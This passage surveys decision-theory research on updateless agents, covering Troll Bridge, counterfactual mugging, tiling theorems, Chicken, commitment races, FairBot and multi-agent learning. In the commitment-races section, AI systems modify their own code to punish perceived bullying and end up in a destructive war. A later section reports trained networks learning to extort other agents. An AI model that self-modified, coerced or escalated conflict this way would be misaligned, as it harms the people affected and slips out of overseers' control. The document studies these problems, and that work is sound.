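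The argument uses Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems that can prove statements about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.

Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets 0". The agent can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose that by day f(n) the agent has a proof of S.
2. It then values crossing at 0 and staying at 5, so the program it thinks best is one that stays.
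3. If it crosses anyway, it must be exploring.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets 0.
5. So if S is provable, S is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

Once the agent has found this proof, it crosses only when exploring. The bridge blows up each time it does, so its experience seems to confirm what it has proved. An agent could cross safely for years before finding the proof, and then never cross on purpose again. A slower-growing f only delays this, because any f that keeps growing will eventually give the agent enough time to find the proof.

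If the agent explored once in a thousand rounds, a policy of crossing would be worth almost 10 on average, yet the agent is convinced that crossing is worth 0, so it isn't just being cautious about a small risk. Exploration saved the agent from a false belief about the $10, but here it gives the troll something to punish.

It is unclear which step a better agent would reject. The agent refuses to cross because crossing would be evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong, much as an agent might refuse to smoke because smoking is evidence of the lesion. A chess player who dismissed a move because only a fool would play it could never discover that the move was good. The player must first work out where the move leads, without assuming that they are a fool. On the other hand, policy selection was only meant to do well when the world responds to what an agent would do, and the troll also responds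 to why the agent crosses.

The argument is also only a sketch, and Demski had not checked it in detail. Paul Christiano doubted it and suggested considering a trader that starts with 90% of the market's money and strongly favors crossing. Demski replied that this trader would lose all its money if the price of a sentence jumps to 1 as soon as someone proves it, but agreed that the argument needed checking. Löb's theorem in its usual form also applies to systems with no limit on proof length, whereas the early market has such a limit. Versions of the theorem exist for limited searches, but someone would have to show that one of them fits this case.

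### Can an agent ignore mathematics?

It is unclear what an agent would have done if a digit of pi had been different, because mathematics itself would have been different, whereas a different coin flip would have changed the world only slightly. Suppose Omega's digit is actually even. To decide whether to pay the $10,000, Omega must work out how the agent would respond if the digit were odd, although any correct calculation shows that it is even. Omega could simulate the agent and make its calculation of the digit come out odd. But the agent might be able to calculate the digit in many ways, and if Omega misses one, the agent will know it is in a simulation. It can then agree to pay, which costs nothing in a simulation, and still refuse whenever the digit really is odd.

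Whether the agent gets the money then depends on how it does its calculations rather than on its policy. This led some researchers to doubt that full updatelessness about mathematics is possible, or even well defined. For instance, an agent whose reasoning relies on a basic property of matrices can't sensibly ask what it would have decided if matrices lacked that property.

Omega may not need to simulate an impossible world, though. Suppose that neither Omega nor the agent has the computing power to find the digit at first, but both do later. Omega starts by estimating the probability that the agent will pay if the digit is odd. Later, if the digit is even, Omega pays $10,000 with that probability, and if it is odd, Omega asks for $100. The best policy is to pay when asked, and nobody has to falsify a calculation. This avoids the problem in the simple mugging, which Demski's procedure already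 handles, but it doesn't explain what it would mean to ignore the mathematics that an agent needs to think at all.

### Open-minded updatelessness

Even an agent that can ignore what it has learned may not want to do so forever. Suppose Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same odd digit, and would have paid $10,000 every week if the digit had been even. The ex ante comparison never changes, so an updateless agent keeps paying as long as Omega keeps asking. Many people who would pay once feel that continuing to pay eventually becomes foolish.

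Strange possibilities in the prior can also fix the agent's policy permanently, as with the foolish early commitments discussed above. If the agent assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a world whose inhabitants would pay it more than about $5 billion for being the kind of agent that refuses Omega in our world, its best policy is to refuse, whatever it later learns. A narrower prior might exclude such possibilities, but an agent needs a broad prior to learn about a world its designers don't fully understand. The influence conditions described earlier avoid the problem only by assuming that the environment doesn't contain links as strong as this.

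LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a compromise in which the agent can make some changes to the probabilities it uses to value policies, but doesn't fully update on its evidence. In the original 2023 version, the agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, or when it changes its mind about the principles for choosing a prior. Someone who had never imagined No-mega, the being that rewards people for refusing Omega, could therefore give it a prior probability on first hearing of it. The agent would not revise its prior after seeing a coin land, since it always knew the coin could land either way.

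Demski has defended a version that allows more updating. On day t, the agent evaluates policies using the probabilities it had on day f(t), where f(t) lags behind t but grows without limit. This extends the 2017 procedure from computation to all kinds of evidence. The agent pays Omega for a while but stops when the digit eventually becomes part of its prior.

Critics ask why an ordinary updateless agent can't do whatever learning is worthwhile. In a comment on *Updatelessness Doesn't Solve Most Problems*, Yudkowsky argues that such an agent never needs to stay ignorant. If it doesn't know which of two envelopes holds $100 and which would cost it $10,000, its policy can be to calculate which is which and then open the one with $100.

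Defenders of the open-minded version reply that this depends on what is in the prior. For example, a machine might give equal probability to two hypotheses about what is valuable. Under one, rainbows are worth 100 and puppies nothing, and under the other, puppies are worth 90 and rainbows nothing. The machine will learn which is true before it makes anything. In the first column of values below, the value under each hypothesis includes only what the machine makes if that hypothesis is true. In the second, it also includes, at full value, what the machine would have made if the other hypothesis had been true.

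| What the machine makes | Counting one branch | Counting both branches |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbows, whatever it learns | 50 | 100 |
| Puppies, whatever it learns | 45 | 90 |
| Whichever it learns is valuable | 95 | 95 |
| Whichever it learns is worthless | 0 | 95 |

In the second case, the updateless machine makes rainbows even after learning that only puppies are valuable. A broad prior will contain many hypotheses as bizarre as this, and an agent that never revises its prior can't get rid of them. A committed updateless theorist can reply that if the machine's prior gives weight to such values, making rainbows is the right choice.

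The main objection to open-mindedness is that it reintroduces updating and its disadvantages. If Omega can foresee that the agent will revise its prior and stop paying, the agent loses the later prizes in the branch where the digit is even. An agent that foresees its own revisions therefore has a reason to prevent them. Allowing only revisions that come from philosophical reflection does not help, because a predictor can respond to the results of reflection as easily as to anything else.

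Defenders can settle for some of the gains. Suppose Omega will ask five times, the agent has $500, and it chooses the number of payments k that maximises the product of its final wealth in the two branches, as in a standard model of bargaining. The product is

($500 − $100k) × ($500 + $10,000k),

which is highest at k = 2, so the agent pays twice and then stops. Critics point out that this merely divides the offers between two policies. The agent still has to give up either the benefits of updating or the benefits of not updating each time Omega asks. They are right that the compromise has a cost, but it may still be better than either extreme for an agent that doesn't fully trust its prior.

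### Letting the problem decide what to ignore

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a version of counterfactual mugging that suggests a less arbitrary way to decide which evidence to ignore. Omega has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. It tosses the coin several times as a demonstration, then once more for money. If the final toss lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10, and if it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100 provided the agent would have paid on heads.

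In one version, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after seeing the same demonstration. The best policy is then to estimate the coin's bias from the demonstration and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. In another version, Omega averages over what the agent would have done after every possible demonstration. The best policy is then to pay regardless of the demonstration, as though the coin were fair. An updateless agent should therefore act as if it had updated on evidence exactly when Omega's prediction takes that evidence into account.

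If the same held for computation, the agent wouldn't need a fixed schedule f, because it would use its later conclusions unless it had a reason not to. But the agent would need sensible beliefs about what depends on the policy, and Demski and colleagues admit that an inductor's earliest beliefs are a terrible prior. It is also unclear what should count as an observation. A thinking agent's state of knowledge includes its whole list of prices, and a sentence describing that list would be much longer than any sentence the market has priced so far. Eisenstat has proposed an extension of logical induction that handles such sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that it will help, but they haven't yet shown that it gives a satisfactory updateless theory.

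### Would an updateless agent stay updateless?

One earlier argument for updatelessness was that agents that update would choose to replace themselves. The argument assumes that updateless agents would not replace themselves. The usual reason, given in *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, is that they already honour every commitment they would have wanted to make. Theorists say a design "tiles" if it would not choose to change itself. For years, the claim that updateless agents tile was only a conjecture. Demski and colleagues sketched several tiling theorems for them in 2025, and knew of none published before then.

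The first theorem is about UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes that the world responds only to outward behaviour, so an agent that rewires itself to pay Omega does as well as one that simply pays. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good counterpart without self-modification, and the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The theorem can be proved in a few lines, but it has little bearing on trust, because a UDT 1.1 agent makes all its choices in a single calculation and never has to rely on reasoning it has yet to do.

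UDT 1.0 is a better test because it chooses its response to each observation separately. Demski and colleagues prove that it never strictly prefers to modify itself in a way that fixes a single later action. They assume that the agent knows what rule it follows and that its separate choices don't conflict as they did in the coin game with the catch. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be without knowing what the choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they accept that this is a strong assumption. An agent that hasn't finished thinking usually lacks this knowledge.

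The assumption that only behaviour matters can also fail. Suppose an engineer can either decide today that a machine will cooperate or let the machine decide in a thousand years. The engineer's decision may be correlated with those of other engineers, and the machine's with those of other advanced machines. The two decisions could then have different ex ante values even if they lead to the same action, and the engineer might do better by fixing the action now than by leaving it to the machine. The theorems exclude such cases by assumption.

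*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption about the value of later choices. If the agent's error about that value is at most ε, its preference for modifying itself is also at most ε. For an agent that learns over many rounds, the average error goes to zero, and the average preference does too under further conditions. These include that the agent's choices under different observations are statistically independent, and that it keeps trying every combination of actions, though less and less often.

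The result with exploration also requires each combination of actions to have a stable average payoff. Troll Bridge breaks this requirement, because crossing is worth 10 or 0 depending on why the agent crosses. An agent that faces a decision only once can't explore. And an agent's average incentive to modify itself can go to zero even if the incentive is strong on rare occasions, one of which might be enough to change the agent permanently.

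In *Coherent Care*, Demski was still working towards a further theorem. The essay argues for updatelessness but acknowledges a disadvantage compared with CDT and EDT. EDT needs only the agent's current beliefs, and CDT needs those beliefs plus causal information. An updateless agent also needs a prior, and someone must decide which mathematical truths that prior should include. Demski suggests that the agent could keep its prior alongside its posterior and let both change over time, which would be another form of open-minded updatelessness.

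## When several agents choose policies at once

In the problems so far, one agent chose a policy and everything else responded to it. If the others are also choosing policies, the agent's dependence function must describe agents who are working out how that agent depends on them. The agent can then evaluate its policies only if it already has beliefs about which policies the others will choose.

### Chicken

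In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each must swerve or go straight. Each cell of the table lists the first driver's utility, then the second's.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose the second driver can predict what the first will do and chooses the best response. If the first driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the second will swerve, so the first gets 1 and the second gets −1. The first driver gains by fixing a policy without regard to the other's choice, much as the shop gained by displaying its policy of contesting complaints. But if both drivers do this, they crash and get −10 each.

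A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each driver goes straight with probability 0.1 and has an expected utility of −0.1. Equilibrium selection is the problem of how agents end up at one equilibrium rather than another. In Chicken, if each driver aims for the equilibrium it likes best, both go straight and crash.

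Now suppose each driver chooses either to commit to going straight or to stay responsive, and two responsive drivers toss a coin to decide who swerves. Two committed drivers get −10 each. A committed driver gets 1 against a responsive driver, who gets −1. Two responsive drivers get 0 on average. These are the payoffs in the table, so choosing policies instead of actions only produces another game of Chicken.

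If a driver's prior gives probability r to the other being responsive, its two options are worth

commit: r − 10(1 − r) = 11r − 10

stay responsive: −(1 − r) = r − 1

and committing is better when r is above 0.9. Two drivers who both put r at 0.95 will both commit, each expecting 0.45, and crash. (An EDT agent who was sure that the other driver reasoned identically would stay responsive, because it would be comparing 0 with −10.)

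### Trying to move first

Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, argues that this is a general problem for updateless agents. An updateless agent has an advantage over an agent that updates, since it can bully the other or refuse to be bullied. In effect it moves first, in the sense that the other agent takes its policy as given, even if it doesn't act earlier in time. Strictly, it wants the *option* of moving first, because one possible policy is to wait and see.

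Two agents can't both have this advantage. Each would like to know how the other will respond to every policy it might choose, but without learning anything that would make it the one who responds. Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Choosing a policy is also harder than choosing an action, because there are far more options and less time to compare them.

Updaters don't see each other's choices in advance either, but they can draw on experience. If drivers from the north have always gone straight and drivers from the south have always swerved, an updater knows which equilibrium it is in. An agent that chooses by a prior from before such experience ignores this knowledge. It could still adopt the policy "follow the local custom, whatever it turns out to be". But that works only if the other driver has adopted it too, and the prior has to make this likely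 before either driver has seen any customs.

Demski therefore thinks that selecting an equilibrium requires some form of learning, but admits that this is an intuition and not a proof. But agents who learn about each other over many rounds are playing a repeated game. By the folk theorem, repeated games usually have a huge number of equilibria, including some very bad ones.

Being smarter than the other player doesn't necessarily help. In the comments on Demski's post, one reader proposes an agent that chooses whichever action it can prove has the best guaranteed payoff. Another asks how a human should play Chicken against such an agent if it had enough computing power to simulate the human's decision. The human should go straight, since the agent will foresee this and swerve, so the better predictor loses, as in Agent Simulates Predictor.

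### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo 2019) describes what may happen when agents understand this advantage. It considers "consequentialists", who choose only by the expected consequences of their actions, even if someone created those consequences to manipulate them. Such agents will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to any credible threat unless their reputation matters more. Each therefore wants to commit before the others do. An agent loses this race if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, so the order again has little to do with clock time.

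Agents sometimes commit to policies without knowing what the others have chosen. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to resist and punish bullying. Each defines bullying as demanding more than a fair share, but each calculates that share with a different bargaining-theory formula. When they meet years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and they end up in an all-out war that neither wanted.

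One objection is that agents this capable would see the danger and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they have an incentive to commit before thinking that far. Another objection is that destructive fights are rare among people today. But people find it hard to bind themselves, and a machine might do it by changing its code. Kokotajlo recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how that would have gone if she could have committed to it.

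Kokotajlo isn't certain the problem is serious. In ordinary life, reputation restrains most bullies, since a child who gives up lunch money once can expect to be asked again. The argument for concern applies mainly when the stakes are very high, when the agents may never meet again, or when each can inspect the other closely enough to make bluffing impossible.

### The trade-off and three replies

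In 2024 Martín Soto argued that updatelessness doesn't solve this problem. A driver that responds to what the other does avoids crashing but gives the other a way to control it, while a driver that ignores what the other does can't be controlled in this way but may crash. Thinking about the other driver can have the same effect as watching it, because a driver can also respond to a good guess about what the other will do.

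An agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on the facts, others can still exploit the dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent is being updateless. Yudkowsky correctly replies that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the agent's prior must still determine in advance which facts will affect its actions. Agents with different priors will differ on which facts these are, and some of their policies will clash. Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem, since coordinating with a rival may be like playing Go against a copy of yourself, which doesn't get easier as you improve.

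One response is to make policies conditional in a way that discourages bullying. A driver facing a committed opponent could go straight with probability s instead of always swerving. The opponent would then expect

(1 − s) × 1 + s × (−10) = 1 − 11s,

which is less than the 0 it would get from a coin toss if s is above 1/11, or about 9%. The same idea can limit the damage from disagreements about fairness. Suppose you think an even split is fair and someone demands 60% of a prize. If you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, the demand brings them less than half the prize on average, and the deal fails only about one time in six.

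This deters only opponents who take your policy into account. Against a driver who has already committed without considering it, going straight 9% of the time lowers your expected utility from −1 to about −1.8. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) illustrates how hard it is to do better. The post first argued that agents could resist one another's influence by committing before they simulated each other. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the scheme could stop a small overlap between commitments from escalating.

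Another proposal is to make commitments binding only after a waiting period, at the end of which each agent could confirm or withdraw its commitment in light of what the others had done. Two drivers who had both announced that they would go straight could then back down. However, the final choice to confirm or withdraw may start a new race, and the delay would not help against agents who can bind themselves privately.

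Agents could also ignore only some kinds of information. One suggestion is to update on calculations but not on observations, so that no agent has a reason to stop thinking. Such an agent would refuse to pay when Omega's mugging depends on a digit of pi that it has already calculated, which defenders of the suggestion regard as an acceptable loss. But in Chicken it might work out that its opponent is committed to going straight, and swerve. It would be safe from this only if most other agents ignored the same kinds of information, and Soto sees no guarantee that they would.

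### Agents that can examine each other

Many people hoped that updateless agents would cooperate once they could read each other's code. The standard example is a program called FairBot, which plays the prisoner's dilemma. In that game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. FairBot searches for a proof that the other player will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one.

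Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though they might seem likely to wait for each other forever. This follows from Löb's theorem, which also caused the trouble in Troll Bridge. Let S be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate".

1. Suppose S is provable.
2. Each FairBot will then find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate.
3. So if S is provable, S is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, S is provable, so both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

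Against a program that always defects, FairBot finds no proof that the other program will cooperate, so it defects and can't be exploited. Its policy responds to the other player's policy, but the other player can't gain anything by bullying it.

For proof-based cooperation to work, each program must have the other's code, the search must run long enough to find the proof, and the proof system must not prove falsehoods. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that much of the earlier work on cooperation between similar agents assumes this kind of transparency. The players must also agree on what counts as cooperating. This is obvious in the prisoner's dilemma, but in Chicken the drivers could prove that they will coordinate without knowing which one should swerve.

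Demski suggests that FairBot's reasoning also involves a kind of learning. We can work out what logical agents of this type will do by stepping through a series of imaginary rounds. FairBot cooperates in the first round, and in each later round it cooperates if the other player has cooperated in every previous round. Game theorists call this strategy Grim Trigger, because a single defection ends cooperation for good. On this reading, FairBot reaches an agreement by responding to an imagined history rather than by choosing blindly.

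### A shared veil needs a shared prior

In some moral theories, people choose rules from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing whose position they will occupy. An updateless agent does something similar when it chooses a policy for all the situations it might face. One might therefore hope that several agents could coordinate by choosing a joint policy from behind the same veil.

However, even impartial agents with the same goal need the same prior to coordinate their policies. For example, two rescuers who can't contact each other must both reach a lost hiker to carry her out. She is near either the north hut or the south hut, and each rescuer chooses the plan that seems best for everyone. One gives the north hut a probability of 0.7 and the other gives it 0.3, so they go to different huts and the rescue fails.

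Demski thinks it reasonable to assume a common prior when one agent coordinates with itself, but not when there are several agents. People's beliefs often agree well enough in practice because they have learned about the same world for a long time, and a veil that removes what they have learned also removes the reason to expect agreement. Demski sees more promise in a veil that agents build carefully from experience, but has no theory of how to build one.

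### Bayesian agents that learn to predict one another

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that agents can reach a Nash equilibrium without starting from a common prior. In their setting, agents play the same game repeatedly, see one another's actions and update by Bayes' rule. If each agent's prior gives positive probability, however small, to the policies the others actually follow, the agents learn to predict one another and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition on the priors a "grain of truth".

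This condition is easy to meet with a small class of policies. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such class consists of the policies of cooperating until round t, or until someone defects, and defecting from then on. An agent that expects its opponent to start defecting in round 20 does best to start in round 19, and that policy is also in the class.

Enlarging the agents' hypothesis classes leads to a circular problem, as Meulemans and colleagues explain. If agent 1's best policy is missing from agent 2's hypotheses, one can add it. But this changes agent 2's beliefs and therefore its best policy, which may now be missing from agent 1's hypotheses. The class has to be a fixed point, meaning it already contains the best responses to beliefs about its own members.

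*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) constructs a very large class of policies that works. It consists of the policies that programs can carry out if they can toss coins and consult a "reflective oracle". A program can query the oracle about whether some program, possibly itself, will take action A with probability greater than p. The oracle returns yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller, and may return a random answer if the two are equal.

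A fixed point is possible because the oracle can answer at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will take action A with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of the answer. No definite answer can be right. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program takes action A with probability exactly 1/2, and the random answer is allowed. The sentence "My probability for this sentence is below 1/2" had a fixed point at 1/2 in much the same way.

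The resulting class contains every policy an ordinary computer can carry out, as well as a best response to every reasonable prior over the class. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem therefore applies, so in a known repeated game the agents eventually play almost as they would in an approximate equilibrium, where no agent could gain more than a tiny amount by switching policies. In matching pennies, for example, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, players who care little about future rounds end up choosing heads about half the time.

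Ordinary Bayesian agents that don't know the game may get stuck, because an agent that wrongly expects an action to be disastrous never tries it. Wyeth and colleagues instead use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. With this method, the probability that each agent is playing a nearly best response approaches 1.

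The theorems don't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. In repeated Chicken, it is an equilibrium for either driver always to go straight while the other always swerves, or for them to take turns. The outcome can depend on the agents' priors and on the oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and all the agents must use the same one. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. The assumption of a shared oracle thus partly replaces that of a shared prior. These agents also update and need many rounds to learn, so the theorems are of little use for drivers who meet only once or who committed before the first round.

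### Agents that predict their own behaviour

Meulemans and colleagues study Bayesian agents that are uncertain about their own actions as well as everyone else's. Each hypothesis describes a whole world, including the agent, so the agent's own choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. The agents reason as in EDT. In what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, including those about how its choices correlate with others' choices, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents whose priors contain a grain of truth approach such equilibria in repeated games.

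Whether agents cooperate can depend entirely on their priors. Suppose two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Defecting alone is worth 3, mutual cooperation 2, mutual defection 1 and cooperating alone 0. Each agent assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from a known distribution. With these payoffs, each agent cooperates when its α is greater than 1/2.

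Every round in which they act alike is evidence that they are copies. Let mₖ be the probability that a policy drawn at random would defect for k rounds in a row against someone who also defects. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

α / (α + (1 − α)mₖ).

Let mₖ be 0.2 + 0.8/2ᵏ, so that a fifth of the policies never stop defecting. If α is 0.25, the probability that the other agent is a copy rises from 25% to 36%, 45% and then 53%, so the agents defect for three rounds and cooperate from then on. If α is 0.15, the probability never rises above 47%, and they defect forever. Both outcomes are subjective embedded equilibria.

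Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large, because a world with two identical agents is much simpler to describe than one with two unrelated agents. This is a good reason for copies to cooperate, but a weaker one for agents that are merely similar.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that trained agents can also learn to cooperate. Their agents were neural networks that played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma and could adapt to an opponent during a game. In half the games, a network played another learning network, and in the other half it played a simple program that chose its moves at random, with fixed probabilities that depended only on the previous round. The networks learned to cooperate with each other, but they learned to defect when they trained only against each other or knew from the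 start whom they were playing.

To find out why, Weis and colleagues trained the networks in stages. A network trained against the simple programs learned to identify its opponent and choose the best response. A new network trained against that one learned to extort it by getting it to cooperate on unfair terms. The responsive driver faced the same problem. But when two extorting networks trained against each other, both became more cooperative. Each could still respond to pressure from the other, unlike drivers who have thrown away their steering wheels.
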